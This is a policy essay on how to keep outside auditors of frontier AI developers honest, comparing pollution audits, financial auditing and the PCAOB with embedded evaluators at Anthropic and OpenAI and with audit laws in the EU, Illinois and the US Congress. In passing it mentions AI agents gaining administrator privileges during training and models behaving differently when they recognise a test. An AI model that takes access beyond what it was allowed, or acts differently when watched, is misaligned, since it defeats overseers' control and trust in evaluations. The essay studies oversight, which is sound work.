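The state of Gujarat requires plants that could pollute heavily to have a private firm audit them every year and report to the state regulator. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative in a two-year field experiment on 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old rules and moved the rest, chosen at random, to new ones:

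1. The plant no longer picked its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff repeated about a fifth of the auditor's measurements, also chosen at random. This is a back-check.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed closely with the back-checks.

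Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant.

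Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between plants), and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. The pollution limits had not changed, so the plants probably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to learn how much they really polluted.

Plants received the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one had the largest effect. Incompetence probably doesn't explain the false reports, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones.

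The result applies only partly to AI. A second reading of a chimney's emissions comes close to the true value, whereas re-running an AI evaluation repeats any flaw in its design. Gujarat's reforms would make a verifier more willing to report what it finds, but they wouldn't improve its tests.

The clustering of reports just below the limit suggests that an AI regulator could also look for this pattern across developers. If 30 reports from several developers fell just below their danger lines and only two fell just above, the regulator should ask why, even though a single score of 46 against a danger line of 50 proves nothing.

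### Financial auditors and the clients who pay them

American companies also pay their own auditors, and in 2001 the arrangement failed at the energy company Enron. Enron had hidden debts and inflated profits while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave it clean opinions. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. The total was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston office that handled the account. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

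Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. Fees on listed companies and brokers now fund the PCAOB. The act also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The client still pays the auditor, but a committee of its independent directors now does the hiring, and the partner who leads the audit must hand over after five years. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's finance chief, the firm can't audit that client until a one-year cooling-off period has passed.

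PCAOB inspectors read the files of selected audits and publish the share with serious deficiencies. A deficiency in the most serious category, "Part I.A", means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Such a finding doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts are materially wrong, according to the regulator's report on Deloitte (PCAOB, 2026). Inspectors also favor risky audits, so the published share doesn't represent audits in general.

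The rate for the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) was 12 percent in 2020, 16 percent in 2021, and 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. It then fell to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025, according to Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Smaller firms did much worse in 2025, with rates of 34 percent at BDO and 33 percent at Grant Thornton. Inspectors found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage firm audits they selected that year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

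The Big Four's improved inspection results are hard to interpret. EY's deficient audits fell from 18 of 64 to three of 64 in one year, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of a change that large by chance at one in 6,000. It leaves open whether the firms did better audits, the inspectors changed their methods, or the regulator, the PCAOB, became more lenient. Ellis (2026) reports that the PCAOB has had its leadership replaced and its budget cut over the past year, under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. Better audits could explain the whole change, but outsiders can't tell, and weakening the inspector at the same time made the figures harder to trust.

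The American record is much better than Gujarat's old one. Missing evidence in an auditor's file is a less serious failing than a false pollution reading, and most of the large audits selected for inspection pass. American auditors face inspections and lawsuits and have seen Andersen collapse, while Gujarat's faced almost no consequences. Payment by the client seems to do the most damage when nobody checks the auditor's work.

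### Anthropic's three kinds of evaluator

Anthropic began setting up embedded evaluations in September 2026, and it has sorted its outside evaluators into three tiers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes how they differ:

- SecureBio, in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish its results.
- Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.
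- METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

METR's six staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in a few categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR funds this work itself.

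Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models, assess their alignment and try to break their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, but it said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

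Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 they formed a joint business group to sell services built on Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture also sells a security product that runs on Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that Accenture expected its work with AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to more than double in the coming year.

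Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture arguably meets that standard. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3 percent a year. But Enron was also a small client of its auditor, Andersen. Pressure on Accenture's evaluators would come from the partners whose bonuses depend on selling Claude, who would have reason to dislike a finding that it is unsafe.

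### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire all give narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. A company may need to vet people who will see its secrets, but it can also use vetting to keep out a known critic. OpenAI could reduce suspicion of this by refusing people only on security grounds and letting the assessor publish how many were refused.

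Boise State Public Radio's report on the agreements describes the limits on access in some detail but doesn't mention who pays. METR takes no payment for such work. For the other assessors, the amount and terms of payment would help readers judge how much an assessor stands to lose by criticizing OpenAI.

Goodfire has the most unusual ties to AI developers. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Mowshowitz took the refusal as a sign of good motives, but he also thought the assignment looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire in a 2025 funding round. Goodfire may do excellent research, but because of these ties readers should treat its findings as coming from a supplier rather than an auditor.

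### What the open letter asked for

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times quotes three minimum conditions, which the table applies to three of the evaluators.

| Condition | Accenture | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|
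| Frontier AI companies don't own or govern the evaluator | Met | Met | Met, though Anthropic has invested |
| The evaluator has no other significant business with them | Not met | Met | Doubtful |
| No payment or reward depends on the findings | Depends on the contract | Met, as it takes no payment | Depends on the contract |

The condition on payment doesn't stop a company from replacing an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Gujarat's old auditors could have met the condition on paper, because a plant didn't need to pay extra for a clean report when it could hire a different auditor the following year. X likewise dropped an auditor that had criticized it under the EU's Digital Services Act. The letter's minimum would therefore exclude a consulting partner such as Accenture but still allow a developer to choose, pay and replace its evaluator.

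### METR's money and its critics

METR is funded by donations and says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But companies give it free tokens and access to models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The free tokens are still a form of support, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The criticism deserves an answer, since the policy described by The Straits Times wouldn't exclude a donor who owns shares in an AI company. METR could respond by publishing its large donors' holdings in the companies it assesses. Personal ties are harder to avoid because few people understand these models, and many of those people have worked together. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once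 worked at OpenAI.

METR's behavior also provides some evidence. In November 2026 it published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, based on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving them roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and that help from AI was a large part of the reason. It published this finding two months after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could state its estimates.

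The study shows that METR will publish an awkward finding about a company it has worked with closely. But it is a mild test, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving quickly. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also agreed with many of the conclusions. A report that stopped Anthropic from launching a product would be better evidence of METR's independence.

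### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI may make employees there more reluctant to do so. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three allege OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies sharing any. Korbak wrote that he was told, only verbally and without examples, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired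 her for opening an executive's email. She said she once had access for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the employees had described. They said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never fired anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had broken policies more than once. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the employees' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside researchers.

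Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and METR declined to comment. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks and keeping personnel files private. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of its case. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the company signed its agreement with METR the following month.

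Whichever account is right, the dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators. Someone who reads that a colleague lost his job over messages to METR, and doesn't know which messages, will probably say less to the next evaluator. That would weaken external review, because METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report corrected an important error only after Anthropic's staff looked into a question from METR.

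A written rule could list what staff may tell an embedded evaluator and protect anyone who keeps to the list, which would help both honest employees and the company. Anthropic has gone some way toward this by encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI, by contrast, limits which employees may talk freely to Apollo.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

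Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $400,000 a year from checking a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. It discovers that the developer understated a score and that the model crossed a danger threshold. If an honest report would lose it the client, reporting honestly would cost it $2 million. If someone rechecks one in five of the verifier's reports, a false report has a 20 percent chance of being exposed, so the penalty must exceed $10 million to make honesty more profitable. If the developer can't end the contract, an honest report costs the verifier nothing, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

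Central payment and outside assignment both reduce the developer's influence over the verifier, and Gujarat provides good evidence that they work when combined with back-checks. China's carbon market shows the risk of relying on central payment alone. Provincial governments commissioned the verifiers there, yet the environment ministry still caught a consultancy tampering with test reports. Back-checks may therefore account for much of the effect in Gujarat.

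Pooled money can come from industry instead of taxpayers. The PCAOB is already funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers, and a similar levy on AI developers could pay for evaluators without letting any one developer set their fees. But the PCAOB's recent history shows that a government can put pressure on the body that controls the money. Donations protect METR from that pressure but expose it to pressure from its donors.

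Assignment by a third party has spread slowly. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its pollution audits in 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Congress considered a similar system for credit-rating agencies, because banks had chosen and paid the agencies that overrated their mortgage securities. Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, but the commission never adopted it. Random assignment is difficult for AI because there are few qualified evaluators. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a lottery among three or four organizations would be easy to predict. An assigning body could instead match evaluators to models by expertise, as long as it doesn't let the developer choose.

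Bans on other business are easier to introduce, and Sarbanes-Oxley shows that an industry can operate under one. The evidence on whether they improve audits is mixed. Some researchers found that US companies that bought more consulting from their auditors around 2000 manipulated their earnings more, while others found that these auditors were just as willing to warn that a client might fail. For AI developers, a strict ban would exclude many large firms with auditing experience. PwC became a reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and in 2025 Deloitte announced that it would give Claude to its staff of about 470,000. A narrower ban could cover only business with the developer under review, but a firm that sells one developer's products would then have a reason to be hard on that developer's rivals.

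The evidence for cooling-off periods is the weakest. The accounting researcher Clive Lennox found in 2005 that US companies whose executives had come from their audit firm received clean opinions more often than other companies. Auditors may go easy on former colleagues, or former auditors may keep better accounts. A long waiting period would also hurt a field with so few specialists, because a researcher who couldn't join a developer for two years might never go into evaluation. A one-year rule for the people who sign a report would do less harm, especially if the evaluator paid part of their salary while they waited.

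None of these remedies gives a verifier a right of access. METR takes no fee from OpenAI, yet OpenAI decides which training run it may study. Anthropic compared METR's role with that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, but a bank can't ask its inspectors to leave. Even those inspectors can grow too close to the people they work beside. An internal review commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York after the 2008 crisis found its examiners too deferential to the banks. Evaluators with desks at Anthropic will be open to the same influence. METR could limit it by regularly moving its staff between companies, but each newcomer would have to learn the systems from the beginning.

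## What do laws and proposals require of developers and verifiers?

A law can give a verifier the right to see a developer's records, which independence alone does not. As of early December 2026, the European Union expected outside testing of the most powerful models, with two exceptions. Illinois had passed the first American law requiring large developers to hire an auditor, starting in 2028. New York and California left the choice to developers, and a more demanding federal bill was still in committee.

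| Rule and status | Who tests | Who verifies | What they verify | Criteria | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | The developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies | The EU's AI Office | The developer's risk assessment and safeguards | The Act, the code and the developer's own framework | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
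| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks | That section and the developer's framework | The public, in summary | Civil penalty, which only the attorney general can seek |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | The developer | A state-recognized verifier, if the developer hires one | AI models and systems | State law | Depends on the engagement | None for going without a verifier |
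| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | The developer | No outsider | Not applicable | The developer's framework | The public and state officials, through the developer's reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The developer | An internal team, then an outside auditor | Whether controls and monitoring work | None yet | A committee of the company's board | None |
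| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (pending bill) | The developer | An auditor the developer hires | Whether the developer followed its framework | The framework, with federal minimum requirements | The public and officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (pending bill) | The developer, and the verifier if its methods include tests | A federally licensed firm the developer hires | Whether safeguards and governance are adequate | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Officials in full on request, and the public with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

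### The European code and its two exceptions

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act gives few details, so in July 2025 a group of independent experts completed a code of practice that companies can follow to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance in other ways.

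The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks and look for others. The four are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories run their own evaluations and must then have qualified independent evaluators run tests, which goes further than checking the developer's results. The code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most tests, more than many outside evaluators have received.

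A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must foresee no new route to harm. But the developer runs those benchmarks. The invented developer's faulty scoring program reported 46 solved research tasks instead of 51. If its previous model had solved 47, the new one would look no more capable, and no outsider would test it.

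The other exception applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but the shortage weakens the rule even if every developer complies.

The developer reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and attaches the outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be 3 percent of that revenue, or $600 million. That is 12 times the $50 million the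 invented developer would save by avoiding a release delay.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026. The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

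Law firms differ in how they describe the scope of the audit Illinois requires. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that auditors will examine model risks and mitigations. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frontier AI frameworks. The quoted wording is narrower, because an auditor could report that a developer followed its framework without judging whether the model is dangerous. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must assess the company's internal controls for compliance.

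The law requires a developer's framework to cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the developer still chooses its tests and danger thresholds.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that the processes work as intended. Such a demonstration resembles a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Illinois also expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, those standards are a detailed set of rules for auditing financial statements, and nobody has written the equivalent for dangerous-capability tests. Auditors in 2028 will have to adapt general assurance standards or devise their own methods.

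McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and can't have a financial stake in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the results. The developer can still replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. The ban on financial stakes may also allow business partners to serve as auditors, since a consulting firm that sells a developer's models doesn't necessarily own a stake in it.

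The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to Wilson Sonsini, and must publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days. The developer therefore controls what most readers see first. A useful summary would name the tests the auditor examined and every departure from the framework, but a developer could truthfully summarize a critical report in a few mild sentences.

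An annual audit also won't necessarily come before a release, which matters most for open-weight models.

### California's verifiers and New York's lighter rule

California has focused on the supply of verifiers. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will set up a process to qualify and designate independent verification organizations (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls it a first-in-the-nation framework for third-party assessments (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

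These laws help a buyer or insurer tell a competent verifier from an opportunist, but they don't require developers to hire a verifier. If a state later decides to require audits, it could start with the verifiers already designated. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state AI standards and safety commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which names the nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source.

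New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and notify the state about serious incidents. Neither it nor California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, requires an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Officials can penalize false statements under such laws, but they must first discover them without help from a verifier.

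Illinois requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and give directors and officers a quarterly summary. An employee who knows about an unreported test run could use this process without first having to trust the outside auditor, though the company would still handle the report. New York has no whistleblower provisions.

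### The White House accord

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals.
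3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports.

The accord's structure comes from corporate finance, where internal auditors, outside auditors and an audit committee do similar jobs. But the accord has no penalties, supervising agency, list of auditors or standard for what auditors must test. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they would write the criteria for their own audits, unlike companies undergoing financial audits.

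Trump called the arrangement "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On October 4, he also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

The accord may still have some effect. A company that promised an outside audit and didn't get one will have to explain why to investors and journalists, and directors who receive a bad report will find it harder to claim ignorance. But neither effect gives the auditor any recourse if the company refuses to hand over a run log.

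### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit. For companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, the bill would also require continuing assessment by a federally licensed independent verification organization.

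The compliance audit resembles the Illinois one. The auditor would report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its own framework and describe any material deviation. A federal official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so the developer alone wouldn't determine the audit criteria.

The licensed verifier has a much harder job, because it must decide whether the developer's safeguards, governance and monitoring are adequate. Under the bill, they are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a verifier values a model's expected benefits at $50 billion and a possible catastrophe at $1 trillion. The model would pass only if the chance of catastrophe were below 5 percent. Verifiers have no settled method for telling a 1 percent chance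 from a 10 percent chance, and the developer would probably supply the forecast of benefits. The bill also provides no method for weighing deaths against dollars.

Some of the bill's other provisions would remove obstacles that outside reviewers have met in practice:

- The developer must give the verifier timely access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems. The verifier must disclose any material limit on its access.
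- The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't veto a harsh one.
- If a state or federal official thinks a redaction in the public version is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days of a request.
- The assessment covers models that the company uses only internally.
- The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat's pollution audits.

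The bill also gives the developer 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about a recommendation, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Fines apply to failures such as refusing access, skipping the assessment or misrepresenting facts in the developer's response, but the bill leaves later regulations to determine when a developer must carry out a correction. Until those exist, a developer could reject the verifier's advice, receive a critical opinion and keep operating the model.

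The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the verifier must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then restrict or suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day. A section heading in the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the imbalance: "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

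Daily fines could make lying expensive. At $1 million a day, they would take 300 days to reach the $300 million needed to deter the hypothetical developer when a verifier re-runs ten of its 60 results. A court would also have to agree that leaving a false statement uncorrected is a continuing violation.

The Under Secretary can raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but can't lower them. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could lower it to cover them.

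### Where the bill stands

The bill was still with its House committees in early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors are rewriting the part that troubled states most, which would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers for third-party audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Trahan's summary of the original bill named the Illinois law as a target. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that under her revised summary of November 19, the bill would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, though the new text hadn't appeared by November 29.

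Industry wants one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, warned that conflicting state rules cost smaller businesses the most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). That complaint is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for audit requirements, since those in Illinois and in the federal bill apply only to very large developers. A company whose audit satisfies Illinois would also probably need little extra work to satisfy a second state with similar rules.

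Democrats won both chambers in November, which makes audit requirements more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who will join the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

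### Four levels of assurance

None of these laws specifies how confident a reader can be in an auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | What it adds | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, mostly about a particular system and heavily dependent on what the company says | Yes, and they recommend it for frontier AI generally |
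| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | As a near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet |

METR's early reviews of Anthropic fit AAL-1 best, because METR depended on the company for facts about training. Its later employee-level access at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2.

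AAL-4 requires more than a financial audit does, because the auditor would have to rule out any large deception instead of accepting a small risk of missing one. The auditor would have to prove that the company has no hidden models, unregistered tests or false logs, and comparing its computing use with the work it declares can't yet prove this. Evaluation awareness is another obstacle, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently, so even an honest company could report a misleading result.

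AAL-4 also faces organizational obstacles. Auditors would have to examine a whole company repeatedly, in something like the depth of the Hugging Face investigation, and see the company's most valuable secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to share directly, but auditors would then have to verify that AI as well. The group also wants companies and governments to pay for research and early trials.

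Brundage and colleagues would have their proposed nonprofit, modeled on the PCAOB, oversee auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and they hope the nonprofit could change its rules at the pace of the private sector. The FRONTIER Act gives most of this work to the Under Secretary, a political appointee, who would grant and revoke verifiers' licenses. A government official has clearer legal authority, but a nonprofit may find it easier to hire specialists. Neither is safe from political pressure, as the PCAOB's recent loss of leadership and budget shows.

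### From checking the process to testing the model

The Frontier Model Forum categorizes outside work by its purpose rather than its depth. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results by checking or repeating existing tests. They can also test whether the results are robust, which may involve trying different methods and so come closer to independent testing. Finally, they can contribute expertise the developer lacks, and may design an entirely new test.

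OpenAI has proposed another arrangement, in which outside assessors start largely from its safety cases. For a training run, a safety case would be an argument that the run is safe enough to start and continue. For example, the developer might claim that its agents can't reach outside computers and offer as evidence the network controls and the results of attempts to break them. An assessor would look for gaps in the argument. When OpenAI learned in July 2026 that its agents had gained administrator privileges, it would have had to revise such a safety case immediately, and an assessor could have asked why training continued.

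Safety cases are standard in hazardous industries such as offshore oil, and they can fail badly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had written its safety case, and the technology company QinetiQ had served as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and that QinetiQ's representative had endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Both companies had completed the required steps without seriously asking whether the aircraft was safe.

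The table lists the main approaches in order, from checks on the developer's process to independent tests. The last column applies each approach to the five correct answers that the invented developer's scoring program rejected.

| Approach | What the outsider does | Would it find the scoring error? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Checks that controls and monitoring work | Only if a control covers scoring |
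| Illinois audit, or the FRONTIER Act's annual audit | Checks compliance with the framework | Only if the framework covers scoring, or the auditor looks further |
| Review of a safety case | Challenges the argument and its evidence | Possibly, if the assessor asks for the transcripts |
| AAL-2 audit | Inspects records, interviews staff and re-runs a sample | Probably, if the sample includes this test and the auditor re-scores it |
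| FRONTIER Act licensed verifier | Judges whether safeguards are adequate, using its own methods | Probably, if its methods include re-scoring |
| Outside evaluation under the EU code | Runs its own tests | It would avoid the faulty program, unless an exception applies |

Moving down the table takes more money and staff time and requires more skill from the outsider. Independent tests also introduce their own errors, so the EU's approach could miss a danger that a developer with better tools would find.

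### Should developers choose among licensed verifiers?

The idea behind California's law and the federal license dates from 2019, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private firms to achieve them. Each regulated company would have to buy supervision from one of these firms. The firms would compete on methods, so a better test could replace an outdated one without a new law.

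The best argument for private verifiers is that they can change their tests faster than legislators can change the law. The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months as a standard, and legislators can't rewrite a statute that often. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases said that private verifiers make the FRONTIER Act "adaptive in a way static rules never could". Private firms can also pay specialists more than a government agency usually can. Under the bill, a verifier applying for a license must submit its benchmarks, its methods and a plan for keeping them up to date, and it can lose the license if technology makes its methods obsolete.

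But competition also rewards leniency when the company under review chooses its verifier. Suppose five licensed verifiers each have a 60 percent chance of objecting to a borderline risk report, independently of one another. A developer that consulted all five before hiring one would find at least one that didn't object about 92 percent of the time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standardized terms that prevent companies from shopping for favorable auditors. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose, but it requires verifiers to show independence from the AI industry and orders Congress's audit office to report each year on whether they remain independent.

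The threat of losing a license is the bill's main protection against lenient verifiers. A verifier can lose its license if a model it approved turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers good reason to record their doubts, but it may also lead them to protect themselves by recommending long lists of corrections, which can turn verification into box-ticking.

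The bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $1 billion in property couldn't sue the verifier. Some protection makes sense, because a nonprofit couldn't insure itself against damage on that scale and might refuse the work. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors, but only for those who follow best practices, and without leaving a gap in liability. The bill protects careless verifiers too, so it removes an incentive that helps keep financial auditors honest.

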